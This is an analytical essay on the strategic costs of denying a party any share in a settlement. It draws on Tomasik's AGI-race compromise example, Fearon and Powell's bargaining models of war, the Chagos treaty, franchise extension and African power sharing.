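# The strategic costs of excluding parties from bargaining over the future

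## What it means to deny a party any share

When rival groups settle who will govern a country, hold a territory or shape the longer future, they sometimes leave one group with nothing, often because the others find its aims wrong or dangerous. The strategic cost of doing so is whatever the others lose when that group reacts, for example by going to war, breaking an agreement or rushing to take control before anyone else can. Political scientists have studied such reactions mostly in civil wars, peace processes and the treatment of defeated states. Philosophers and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have studied a more abstract version, in which rivals divide the whole future but disagree about what a good one would be.

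In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) imagines deep ecologists and animal welfarists racing to control the first artificial general intelligence (roughly, an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can). The deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the suffering of the animals in them. The animal welfarists want to end that suffering, even if most wild habitats have to go. Tomasik assumes that the winner can impose its values on everything within humanity's reach.

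Tomasik scores the result for each side from 0, if the other side wins, to 100, if it wins itself. The sides have equal resources, so each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the race has an expected value of 50 to each. If they make a deal instead, the welfarists get rid of about 60 percent of the suffering wild animals, but they start with the ones the ecologists would miss least, such as insects that no large animal depends on, and they keep some of every species. Robot animals and simulations without suffering fill part of the gap. Tomasik guesses that each side would rate this deal at about 60, and a certain 60 is better than an expected 50.

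The extra ten points exist because the two sides do not want exactly opposite things. If every gain for one were an equal loss for the other, no division could improve on the gamble for both of them, and Tomasik concedes this in a footnote about a faction that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples. (He also allows for agents who would sooner gamble, because to them half the universe is worth much less than half as much as all of it. He thinks they are rare.)

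The philosopher Toby Ord calls deals of this sort moral trade, which he defines in *Moral Trade* (2015) as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. The two gifts would more or less cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, and each would rather see it receive $2,000 than see $1,000 go to each side of the gun debate. So they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead, though neither has changed their mind about guns.

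A *value holder* is a person, group, state or other agent with aims for the future that it would use resources or power to pursue. Rebecca, Christopher, the ecologists and the welfarists are all value holders. A *share* is what a settlement gives a value holder to use for its own aims, whether money, land, offices or a say in decisions. The *disagreement point* is what each party can expect if the parties make no bargain. In the AI race it is 50 for each side. Ord calls this the default, and points out that a party free to refuse will turn down any option it thinks is worse.

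### Why the weak already get little

Tomasik then makes the two sides unequal, giving the ecologists an 80 percent chance of winning and the welfarists 20 percent, which moves the disagreement point to 80 and 20. Many divisions would still leave both better off than racing. He chooses among them using a rule from the mathematician John Nash, multiplying the two sides' gains over the disagreement point and picking the division with the largest product.

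The rule requires an assumption about which divisions are possible. Tomasik uses the curve E = 100 − A²/100, where E is the value to the ecologists and A is the value to the welfarists. The product peaks on that curve when the welfarists get about 34 and the ecologists about 88. Both do better than they would by racing, the welfarists by 14 points and the ecologists by 8, but the result still follows the odds closely. At odds of 98 to 2, the same rule and curve give the welfarists about 9 and the ecologists about 99.

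Tomasik argues that compromises follow power, whatever our intuitions about fairness and democracy, and he sees no way around this. Power here means the chance of winning if the contest continued, so it includes prospects as well as present strength. He thinks the movement to reduce wild-animal suffering is small now but could grow a great deal, so he would not settle early on poor terms.

Tomasik's least comfortable case is the invented Farmer Joe, who believes that African Americans deserve to be slaves and does not want to be talked out of it. Tomasik reckons that a power-weighted compromise between Joe and the opponents of slavery would be more than 99 percent against slavery, because Joe's side has almost no chance of controlling the future. Alternatively, the opponents might give Joe something else he wants, such as a couple of extra shirts, in return for letting them try to persuade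 him.

On this account, then, including everyone is far from treating everyone equally. For a weak party, the practical choice is between a small share and none. How much that difference matters depends on what the party wants. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes one party that wants a pleasant and fairly ordinary utopia and another that wants as much total wellbeing as the universe can hold. If the first takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they hoped for, although the Milky Way is a tiny part of the whole. A small share does much less for a party whose satisfaction rises in proportion to the resources it controls. Two such parties have little to offer each other if they want different things made out of the same matter.

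With three or more parties, a division can leave every party better off than fighting would and still fail because, as Tomasik notes, some of them may do better by making a separate deal among themselves. The party they leave out may have been entirely willing to bargain.

### Talks, benefits and later decisions

People use "exclusion" to mean several things, and a party can be excluded in one sense but not another. Esra Cuhadar (2020), in *Understanding Resistance to Inclusive Peace Processes*, separates inclusion in the process, meaning whose voices count in the negotiation, from inclusion in the outcome, meaning who has a place in state institutions and who receives rights and entitlements. Inclusion in the outcome can usefully be divided further into the benefits a party receives and its power over later decisions.

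The Chagos Islands in the Indian Ocean show how a party can be absent from the talks and still appear in the settlement. Britain removed the islanders in the 1960s and 1970s to make way for a military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. In May 2025 Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty that would hand sovereignty to Mauritius and keep the base under British control for 99 years. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2025), the two governments held 13 rounds of negotiations, and Britain consulted the United States, which shares the base, throughout. Three claimants, one of them born on Diego Garcia, went to court arguing that the British government had not consulted the Chagossians. Africanews' *UK High Court blocks legal challenge to Chagos agreement with Mauritius* (2026) reported that in March 2026 a judge refused them permission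 to proceed because English courts had already rejected essentially the same arguments.

Yet the two governments' treaty allows Mauritius to resettle the Chagossians on any of the islands except Diego Garcia, and commits Britain to pay into a trust fund for them, which the Library of Congress (2025) put at £40 million. So far these are promises. According to the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), Britain's Parliament did not pass the necessary legislation and the United States withdrew its support. In September 2026 the British defence secretary acknowledged that the agreement could not go ahead without American backing.

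The same fund is also an example of exclusion from benefits. A draft Mauritian law would count only people born on the islands before the end of 1973, and their children, as Chagossians, leaving out grandchildren and later generations. allAfrica's *Des inquiétudes exprimées sur la gouvernance du Trust Fund par Chagossian Voices* describes a letter to British ministers in which Chagossian Voices, an organisation of community leaders and members of the diaspora, objected to this definition. The organisation also objected that the Mauritian government would have almost total control over appointments to the fund's board, a complaint more about decisions than money.

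Norway benefits from the European Union's single market but has no vote on its rules. It is not an EU member, but through the European Economic Area (EEA) agreement, in force since 1994, it takes part in the market on the same footing as members, with exceptions such as farming and fisheries. In return, it keeps adopting the EU's new market rules. A committee that reviewed the arrangement in 2024 found that Norway has real opportunities for influence, since it has ties to 32 of the EU's 48 agencies. But the committee also acknowledged, in the Norwegian government's *The Committee's main findings, assessments and recommendations*, that the EU's decision-making bodies are closed to non-members. The head of the committee's secretariat told the University of Oslo in an interview that an earlier review had described the bargain as a surplus of benefits and a deficit of co-determination.

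Norway chose this position, and most of its elected politicians still support it, so its case is not a story of grievance. It shows that a party can do well for decades under rules it has no vote on, at least while its interests stay close to those of the parties that do vote. When those interests diverge, benefits without a vote are less secure. Forethought points out that a majority may ban something that matters little to it but a great deal to a minority.

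A party can also be included in talks and gain very little. Cuhadar describes "symbolic" inclusion, in which those in power open a process to recover lost legitimacy and then obstruct whatever threatens their position. Her example is the Egyptian military, which agreed to a national dialogue in 2011 under pressure from mass protest and later sabotaged it.

*Exclusion* in the strict sense means denying a party any share, so that it gets no benefits and no power over later decisions. Keeping a party out of the talks is a separate act. It makes exclusion easier, because nobody has to refuse the party in person, but the Chagossians' case shows that negotiators can do one without the other.

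### Fighting, defecting and racing

A party that is offered nothing can fight. In the 80–20 version of Tomasik's example, the welfarists can expect 20 points from the contest, so an offer of zero gives them a reason to continue it, and the ecologists then lose the 8 points a deal would have brought them. Tomasik cites the political scientist James Fearon for the related claim that two states with full information should always prefer some negotiated division to war.

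An excluded party can also defect by breaking an agreement already in force, such as a ceasefire, a constitution or a treaty. Ord's discussion of trust suggests why exclusion would encourage this. Many agreements resemble a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. People keep such agreements partly because they expect to deal with each other again, and cheating would lose them the benefits of those future dealings. A party that expects no such benefits lacks this reason to comply.

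The last possibility is to race to settle the matter before the others can. Racing need not involve an attack. The party hurries to reach a position from which it can no longer lose, and it may do so before anyone has refused it anything, if it suspects that a rival who got there first would leave it with nothing. Tomasik treats the race for general AI as a prisoner's dilemma that the parties play only once, so the prospect of later rounds can't deter them from defecting. He adds that the parties can still choose to cooperate at each of the many smaller steps along the way.

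None of these reactions is automatic. A party with a very small chance of winning a damaging contest may do best to accept its exclusion and complain. The Chagossians, who have no army and no veto over the treaty, sued and lost. If all excluded parties were in that position, leaving them out might be unjust, but it would do the others very little harm.

### The worry about paying

One argument for excluding some parties is that bargaining with them can encourage people to do harm, or threaten it, in order to be paid to stop. Ord gives a mild example, in which someone who thinks animals do not matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. In a harsher example from Forethought, Bob cares about cruelty to animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless he gives her resources. This is extortion, because Alice demands payment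 for not doing a harm she would otherwise have no reason to do. Whether or not Bob pays, he will probably think the world is worse because Alice is in it. Ord replies that people will stop offering such payments if they come to believe that the offers do more harm than good. This seems right for private bargains about diet, but it is less reassuring when the threat is war, since whoever refuses to pay may then have to fight.

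Giving an enemy a share may also strengthen it. By definition, a party can use its share for its own aims, which may include getting a larger share next time. If Tomasik is right that bargains reflect the parties' power, the problem compounds, because land or money granted today can improve a party's odds in a later contest, and its next claim will grow accordingly.

Some people would refuse to make a concession even if it were certain to bring peace. Ord accepts that many moral views contain side constraints, rules a person may not break whatever the benefit, and that people who hold such views cannot agree to break those rules as part of a bargain. In the Farmer Joe example, even if a settlement is more than 99 percent against slavery, those who sign it have agreed to slavery if the remaining fraction of a percent means that somebody is a slave. Giving Joe the shirts is much easier to defend,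 since it enslaves nobody.

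## Why a party offered nothing may fight

Every side in a war loses lives and money, including the winner, so both sides would have done better to agree at the start on whatever terms ended it. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats this as the central puzzle about war. He argues that an explanation of war has to say what kept the two sides from reaching a peaceful division that both preferred to fighting. Showing that a state expected to gain more from fighting than it would lose isn't enough, because there should still have been such a division.

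A party that is offered nothing may fight simply because the offer was too low. Fearon's model shows how large an offer would have been enough, and what the other side lost by refusing to make it.

### The smallest share that buys peace

Suppose two parties dispute a prize worth 1 to each of them, such as a territory or control of a government, and the dominant party is considering offering the other nothing. If they fight, the excluded party takes the whole prize with probability p, and each side loses c whether it wins or not. Fighting is worth p − c to the excluded party and 1 − p − c to the dominant one. The excluded party will accept any share of at least p − c, and the dominant party will give up at most p + c. The *bargaining range*, the set of divisions that every party prefers to fighting, lies between those two shares. It is 2c wide, so it exists whenever c is greater than zero.

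Let p be 0.3 and c be 0.1. The excluded party expects 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from a fight, so the dominant party can avoid one by offering a share of 0.2 and keeping 0.8. (Strictly, 0.2 leaves the excluded party indifferent, and a slightly larger offer makes it prefer peace.) If the dominant party offers nothing, the excluded party fights, and the dominant party expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. This is 0.2 less than it could have kept, a loss equal to both sides' costs of fighting added together.

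The share needed to avoid a fight and the loss from refusing to give it are both 0.2 only by coincidence. If the excluded party's chance of winning were 0.6, the dominant party would have to give up 0.5 to avoid a fight, but refusing would still lose it 0.2, leaving it with 0.3 instead of 0.5. The excluded party gets the same whether it fights or accepts the offer, so the dominant party keeps everything saved by avoiding a fight. The political scientist Robert Powell concludes in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that a state which knows exactly the least its rival will accept, and can make one final offer, always does better to offer that amount than to fight, however large it is.

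A party will accept an offer of nothing only when its chance of winning, p, is no greater than its cost of fighting, c. With a 5 percent chance of winning and costs of 0.1, it expects to lose 0.05 by fighting, so it accepts getting nothing. But Fearon measures costs relative to how much the party values the prize, so a party that cares more about the prize is more likely to fight. Suppose two movements have the same small army and an 8 percent chance of victory. The first has costs of 0.1 and doesn't fight. The second cares twice as much about the prize, so the same casualties amount to costs of only 0.05, and it fights.

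In Powell's own version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize but does the loser no other harm. An excluded party with probability p of winning therefore expects p(1 − d) from fighting. This is above zero if the party has any chance of winning, so a party with nothing to lose outside the prize will always reject an offer of nothing. Most real parties can also lose their lives, homes or freedom, but a government that has already taken much of this away has removed some of their reasons not to fight.

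People are often excluded on the grounds that they would do something dreadful with their share. Neither version of the model includes this reason, but it can be added. If each unit the excluded party controls does the dominant party one unit of harm, on top of the loss of the unit itself, conceding 0.2 leaves the dominant party with 0.6. Fighting leaves it with only 0.3, because the excluded party might win and do the dreadful thing with the whole prize. The added harm therefore increases how much the dominant party loses by refusing to concede.

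The result reverses if even the smallest share causes the full harm. If that harm reduces the dominant party's payoff by 0.5, peace is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 to it, while fighting is worth 0.45, because there is a good chance that the harm never happens. Someone who thinks that one slave is nearly as bad as a thousand is in this position with Farmer Joe, at least if Joe won't accept shirts instead of slaves.

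### Guessing the price

Suppose now that the dominant party knows only that the excluded party's chance of winning is either 0.3 or 0.1. The excluded party would accept a share of 0.2 in either case, leaving the dominant party with 0.8. If the dominant party offers nothing, it keeps the whole prize when its rival is weak and gets a fight worth 0.6 when its rival is strong. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rival is weak, offering nothing is worth 0.84 on average (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6). This is more than 0.8, so it will offer nothing and run a 40 percent risk of war.

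Exclusion can lead to war without anyone making a mistake, because it can be a reasonable bet on the other side's weakness that turns out wrong. Fearon proves a general version of this, in which a state that doesn't know its opponent's costs of fighting, and doesn't much fear its own, will usually do best by grabbing enough to create some danger of war.

The dominant party can't find out whether another party is strong by asking, because a weak party would also claim to be strong. A successful bluff gets it 0.2, and honesty gets it nothing. The dominant party therefore ignores such claims, and a party that really is strong has to show it by doing something a weak party would find not worth doing. Fearon's examples include building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. These signals may carry a real risk of war, which is partly why they are convincing. An excluded group that could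 fight may find that nobody believes it can until it starts.

Fearon sees this in the July crisis of 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". German leaders knew that Russia had reason to give such warnings whether or not it meant them.

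In 1904, Russia underrated Japan. Japan repeatedly offered to compromise over Korea and Manchuria, but the Tsar's government made no real concessions. It was almost certain that it could beat Japan, and it doubted that Japan would dare to attack. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if his forces struck at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces than Russia had about Japan's, and it knew how much its own army had improved over the previous decade. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said so. States also tend to keep their military plans secret, since an enemy who knows them will fight better.

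Powell thinks ignorance of this kind can explain only so much, because it should diminish once the fighting starts. After a few years of combat, the two sides usually have a fair idea of each other's strength and determination. Yet he cites figures from Fearon's later work showing that, of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell instead emphasizes commitment problems, in which a deal fails because one party will later have reason and power to break it, often because the balance of power is shifting.

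### Gamblers, thrones and holy places

Fearon's result assumes that each side either prefers half the prize for certain to a fifty-fifty chance of all or nothing, or is indifferent between them. Tomasik allows for rare agents that would strongly prefer the gamble. His example is an agent that wants to build a single happy brain and thinks the brain's value rises with the square of its size, so half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much to it as all the matter.

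If this agent is the excluded party, with p at 0.3 and c at 0.1, fighting is still worth 0.2 to it, but it now needs a share of about 0.45, because the square of its share must be at least 0.2. The dominant party will give up no more than 0.4. No fixed division satisfies both, so they fight even though each knows everything about the other.

Fearon compares a state leader with such tastes to a compulsive gambler. He doubts that there have been many, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. The assumption seems safe enough for people who want to keep territory and office, but less certain for a movement for which anything short of total victory is close to worthless.

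Bargaining can also fail when the prize can't be divided. One dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War, for example, was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle lead rational states to war, but he doubts that this happens often. Most disputes involve several issues, so a party that loses on one can gain on another. States can also pay each other. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war. Another option is to allocate the prize by lottery, as Mafia families have done with building contracts. The Spanish throne was indivisible for political reasons. Two kings could have taken turns on it, but Fearon thinks this would have broken so many conventions that it would have been unworkable at home.

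Powell goes further and denies that indivisibility explains war even in principle. He points out that a war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery. If the excluded party had a 30 percent chance of winning the war, both sides would be better off drawing lots at the same odds, because they would avoid the destruction. The argument also applies to risk-loving parties. Tomasik's agent would reject any fixed share below 0.45 but accept a 20 percent chance of the whole prize, and the dominant party would give up no more on average than it would to satisfy an ordinary rival.

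But that draw would usually leave the agent with nothing. The agent would still have its army and could expect 0.2 from a fight. Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court only if the loser can't go to court afterward. So a bargain always exists in theory, but the parties may have no way to hold each other to it.

People's attachment to holy places and national symbols is harder to fit into Fearon's model, which assumes that a larger offer is always more attractive than a smaller one. *Omission and Compromise*, a study of political groups in Italy, defines a sacred value as one that people treat as having infinite or transcendental meaning, so that they refuse to trade it for other things. Sacred values need not be religious, and the study's examples include flags and national holidays. Tomasik notes that offering people money to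 give up a sacred value seems to make them less willing to compromise. Powell's lottery doesn't obviously solve this, since people who would find a cash offer insulting might well also object to drawing lots for a shrine.

*What Sustains Wars*, which draws on behavioural and brain studies of committed fighters and violent extremists, concludes that programmes that try to buy off devoted enemies with material incentives "could well backfire". This warning is based on the most devoted people, who may be a small part of any movement, so it doesn't show that settlements with whole movements fail. Another paper, *Neural and Behavioral Correlates of Sacred Values and Vulnerability to Violent Extremism*, cites evidence that social exclusion leads people who already identify strongly with a group to behave in more extreme ways on its behalf. If something similar happens when a settlement leaves a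 group out, exclusion would make the group demand more in return for peace while offering it nothing. The evidence is only suggestive, because being shunned is not the same as being denied a share.

Tomasik adds that people are more willing to compromise on one sacred value in return for another. This may favour offering shares rather than payments. A community that would never sell its claim to one holy site might give it up for recognised authority over another, because it would be trading one duty for another without putting a price on either.

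### What happens in the laboratory

Experimenters can set the odds and costs of a fight, whereas historians can rarely observe a party's true chance of winning or the lowest offer it would have taken. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (Herbst, Konrad and Morath, 2015), pairs of players bargained over a sum of money, knowing that they would have to fight for it if they failed to agree. In a fight, both players spent money on effort, and each player's chance of winning was equal to their share of the total effort. The stronger player paid less for each unit of effort.

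The main experiment had 288 participants, 72 in each of four versions. In two versions the players were nearly equal, with effort costing one player 4 and the other 5. In the other two the costs were 2 and 7. At each level of inequality, one group of pairs received a proposed split of the prize from the laboratory, acting as mediator, and either player could reject it. In the other group, which had no mediator, both players simultaneously named the amount they wanted. If the two demands added up to more than the prize, the players fought.

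If players care only about money, the weaker player in the lopsided version wins 22 percent of the time but, after paying for effort, can expect only about 5 percent of the prize from fighting. The mediator offered a share equal to the player's chance of winning, so the weaker player could have 22 percent of the prize without a fight. In Fearon's model this is a generous offer, more than four times the least the player should accept.

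Yet a significant number of pairs fought in every version. When the mediator proposed the split, the weaker player was more often the one who started the fight, and greater inequality made no significant difference to how often pairs fought. When players named their own demands, conflict became more likely as inequality grew. If these players reached agreement, the weaker one often got nearly all of the money saved by not fighting, the reverse of what happens when a dominant party makes a single final offer.

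Herbst and colleagues relate the weaker players' behaviour to a "desperado effect" from evolutionary biology. A permanently weak animal that always gives way will always lose, so it may do better to take a bad gamble. The weaker players gave up certain money for a small chance of finishing ahead of the stronger player. If excluded parties in real conflicts think like this, p − c underestimates what it takes to satisfy them, and some will fight even when their odds are too poor to justify it. However, the students risked only a few euros, and people whose villages may be destroyed have more reason to be careful.

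Other experiments that Herbst and colleagues review suggest that paying helps, but that people don't bargain quite as the theory predicts. In work by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, players used side payments to avoid conflict, and larger payments made conflict less likely. Anbarci and Feltovich changed what players would receive if talks failed, and found that players adjusted their demands less than they should have because they stuck closely to an even split. A weak party that thinks half is the natural division may be insulted by an offer that matches its real prospects.

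Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, tested Fearon's two main explanations for war by isolating each in the laboratory. The commitment problem made conflict much more common, while private information made no significant difference. But power was shifting between the players in the games Quek compared, so private information could still matter when the balance of power is steady and a party's strength is the main thing its rival doesn't know.

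In another experiment with shifting power, *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley found that bargaining broke down more often when the future mattered more to the players. In an experiment by Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), high fighting costs gave the players a reason to settle, but these costs almost eliminated preventive wars only when the rising power's first offer was large enough.

### Leaders who do not pay for the war

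Fearon treats each party as a single, rational actor. This leaves out the possibility that leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and civilians bear the costs. He considers this problem very important in practice, but sets it aside to find out whether war can happen without it.

Suppose the leader of the excluded movement bears none of the losses from fighting, and gains prestige and control of the organisation that are worth 0.15 to him whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 0.45 to him, but the dominant party will concede no more than 0.4, so he prefers to fight. The movement as a whole would accept 0.2, but he negotiates on its behalf. The dominant party might be able to buy him off separately with an office or a pension, at the risk that his followers will carry on without him.

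Overconfidence can also close the bargaining range. If the excluded party believes it has a 60 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 0.5. If private information explains this belief, the two sides could in principle share what they know and agree on the odds. But better information may not change a belief that comes from nationalist rhetoric about the courage of the party's soldiers.

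Domestic politics can also keep the dominant side from making an offer. Fearon observes that rulers in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries could trade territory much more easily than their successors, partly because nationalism later made such deals politically damaging at home. A government whose supporters would remove it for conceding anything may offer nothing and accept the war, even though its country would have been better off making a concession.

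## When a promised share cannot be trusted

In the bargains described so far, the dominant party hands over the share it offers at once. Most real shares arrive over time. A cabinet post or a portion of a country's oil revenue is worth having only while the stronger side keeps to the agreement. A party that expects to grow weaker may turn down a generous offer and fight if it thinks the agreement will be worth very little once it can no longer punish anyone for breaking it.

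### Fighting before the odds get worse

Powell traces this kind of war to four conditions. The parties are dividing benefits that arrive over time, and they can't commit to how they will divide them in the future. Either party can use force to secure an expected share of all future benefits. Using force destroys some of the benefits. Finally, the balance of power is shifting.

Suppose the benefits come in three rounds worth 1 each. Either party can start a war in any round. The winner takes the benefits of that round and all later ones, and each side takes a one-time loss of 0.1 from the fighting. The declining party would win a war in the first round with probability 0.5, but its chance falls to 0.1 from the second round on.

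Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 = 1.4 to the declining party. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole first round, worth 1. For the last two rounds, it can count only on what it could extract by threatening war, which is 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The best credible peace offer is therefore worth 1.1, less than the value of fighting, so it fights.

The war is also worth 1.4 to the rising party, which means that the two sides together expect 2.8 out of a possible 3. If the rising party could bind itself to hand over 0.4 in the last two rounds instead of 0.1, the declining party would do as well as in a war and the rising party would keep 1.6. It would gladly make that promise in the first round. By the second round it would have no reason to keep it, and the declining party can work this out in advance. (Letting the declining party make all the offers raises its best credible peace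 to 1.3, which is still too little.)

In this example, the rising party would give the declining party everything in the first round, but war still breaks out because of what the declining party expects to happen afterwards.

Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when power shifts more from one round to the next than a war would waste. In the example, the rising party could secure 1.4 by fighting in the first round and 1.7 by fighting in the second, and this increase of 0.3 is larger than the 0.2 a war would waste. If the declining party's chance fell more slowly, to 0.3 in the second round and 0.1 only in the third, that party could still extract 0.5 in the second round, and peace would be worth 1.5. It then wouldn't fight, even though it would end up just as weak.

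An advantage in striking first creates the same difficulty, because a side that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, Powell's formula implies that no division is safe when attacking first instead of second raises a side's chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points.

Powell describes a different reason for war that applies to parties determined to concede nothing. Deterring a dissatisfied rival costs money every year, and over time the total may exceed the cost of trying to destroy the rival once. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

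### Votes instead of payments

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) presents a model of why nineteenth-century elites gave the vote to people who were likely to tax them. In the model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. Each year there is a chance, q, that the poor are in a position to revolt, perhaps because of a war or an economic slump. If they revolt, they win, the elite loses everything, and part of the country's wealth is destroyed. The elite can prevent a revolt by paying the poor a transfer or by giving them the vote, after which the majority sets taxes permanently.

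The elite would rather pay transfers than extend the vote, because it can stop paying once the threat of revolution has passed. The poor know this. If the threat has a one in ten chance of returning each year, they can expect a transfer this year and in about a tenth of later years, whereas democracy would bring one every year. If even the largest transfers the elite can make on those terms are worth less to the poor than revolting, only extending the vote will prevent a revolution.

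The poor might deter the elite from breaking a promise by threatening to punish them the next time the poor are strong. Acemoglu and Robinson find in an appendix that this threat makes transfers sufficient in more cases. It doesn't help if the poor are strong too rarely, because their next chance to punish the elite is too far away.

A well-organised majority can threaten revolution often, so the elite will soon have to pay it again, and the majority can trust promises of future payments. Acemoglu and Robinson's model therefore predicts that such a majority is less likely to get the vote. They think this explains why Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, got Bismarck's welfare programme in the nineteenth century but no real democracy until 1919, while Britain and France extended the franchise.

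They cite Britain's prime minister, Earl Grey, who told Parliament in 1831, "The Principal of my reform is to prevent the necessity of revolution." In 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park, a second reform raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. The new voters, or their children, did get redistribution. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 percent in 1927.

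Elites may also have had reasons of their own to widen the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that a narrow electorate encourages politicians to compete by handing out favours to particular members of the elite, while a broader one pushes them towards programmes that benefit many people. If such programmes are valuable enough, most of the elite will support reform even if the people without votes pose no threat. Lizzeri and Persico think the record of public spending and party competition in nineteenth-century Britain fits this account.

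The objection is most persuasive for the first British reform, in 1832, which raised the electorate to 813,000 and left 23 million people without a vote. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform that leaves the poor outvoted has no value as a commitment. They reply that adding a middle class to the model would allow gradual extensions of the vote, and in later work, including *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), the elite can give up power by degrees. Grey's speech doesn't settle the matter, because he was a prime minister trying to persuade a reluctant Parliament and had good reason to talk about revolution.

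Fear seems to explain the timing of some reforms better than efficiency does. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany preceded democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. It is unlikely that elites in all four countries happened to discover the benefits of better public spending that year.

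Giving people property can sometimes substitute for giving them the vote, because they keep the property after the threat that prompted the transfer has passed. Acemoglu and Robinson note that South Korea redistributed half of its agricultural land in 1949, and Taiwan about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, when both governments feared that communism would spread from China. Both societies stayed relatively equal, and neither democratised until much later.

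### A rival inside the government

A vote is a safer concession than a transfer only if the ruler can't cancel elections. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) argue that an agreement really shares power only if it shifts enough power to make breaking it harmful to the ruler. Courts and legislatures can do this in some countries, but where institutions are weak, a ruler who can create a parliament can usually close it. The challenger may then need a force of its own, such as troops it commands or ministries it controls. It can use these to defend its share, but also to take the ruler's.

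*The Enemy Within* (Roessler 2011) uses this danger to explain why African rulers exclude ethnic groups even though exclusion may lead to civil war. In many of these regimes, several factions share control of the army and police. No faction can be sure that the others won't use their soldiers to seize power, so each tries to protect itself, and the ruler may remove his partners before they can remove him. Excluding them makes a coup harder by reducing their access to the center of power, but it also leaves them with a grievance and, often, military experience.

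Roessler tested this by combining the Ethnic Power Relations data, which record ethnic groups' access to central government, with his own data on the ethnicity of coup and rebellion plotters in Africa. He found that ethnic exclusion there replaces a risk of coups with a risk of civil war. Rulers were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them take power than other groups in government. In the first three years after such a purge, the former allies and members of their ethnic group were sixteen times more likely to rebel than when they held top positions in the regime.

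The last figure compares a group's risk of rebellion with its own earlier risk, which may have been very low. It also doesn't show that the purge caused all of the increase, because a ruler is most likely to purge people he already suspects, and some of them would have fought anyway. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* focuses on this reverse causation, in which the level of threat determines whether a government shares power.

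Exclusion may also protect rulers against coups less than Roessler's trade-off suggests. *Leader culpability and coups during civil war* (Sudduth 2020) cites evidence that coup attempts are about 82 percent more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. If a purge starts a civil war, the ruler may then face a coup by the officers he kept.

Yet some rulers do share power with groups that could overthrow them. *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States* (Roessler and Ohls, 2018) argues that this happens when both the ruling group and its rival can mobilise strongly enough to fight their way back into government. The ruler includes the rival because excluding it would start a war he might lose. The rival has a reason not to seize all the power, because the ruling group could then start such a war itself. Each side's ability to fight enforces the agreement without a court or a foreign guarantor.

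Roessler and Ohls, according to a draft by Paine, measure a group's ability to threaten the ruler by whether it is large and lives close to the capital. A ruler can exclude small, distant groups without much fear for his own position, and any promise he makes them is hard to enforce. Sharing power is risky even between strong groups. A review of Roessler's 2016 book, *Ethnic Politics and State Power in Africa*, reports that when both sides are strong, rebellion becomes less likely but coups become more likely.

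Erica De Bruin's research on Burundi and Guinea-Bissau, which Hamilton College summarises, suggests that bringing former enemies into the state can also give established elites a new motive for a coup, because they fear losing status.

Former comrades don't always turn on each other, either. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, find that regimes founded by rebels tend to last a very long time. To win a long war, a rebel leader has to delegate authority to his commanders, and they learn whether they can trust each other. This is in tension with Roessler's finding about purged allies. Perhaps years of fighting together build a trust that a quick conspiracy doesn't.

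### When the share makes the rival stronger

*The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine, 2024) adds these dangers to a model like Acemoglu and Robinson's, in which an opposition can threaten revolt only from time to time. The ruler can offer temporary payments, or he can share power, which guarantees the opposition a minimum income in every later period. But sharing power also raises the opposition's chance of winning if it revolts.

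In the earlier one-round bargain, an excluded party has a 0.3 chance of victory and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, so a share of 0.2 would satisfy the party. But if the ruler can credibly give it only ministries and army commands, and these raise its chance of victory to 0.6, the party can then demand 0.5, leaving him with 0.5. He can expect 0.6 if he refuses and fights at once, so he excludes the party even though he knows it will revolt. If the posts raised its chance only to 0.4, he would share power and keep 0.7.

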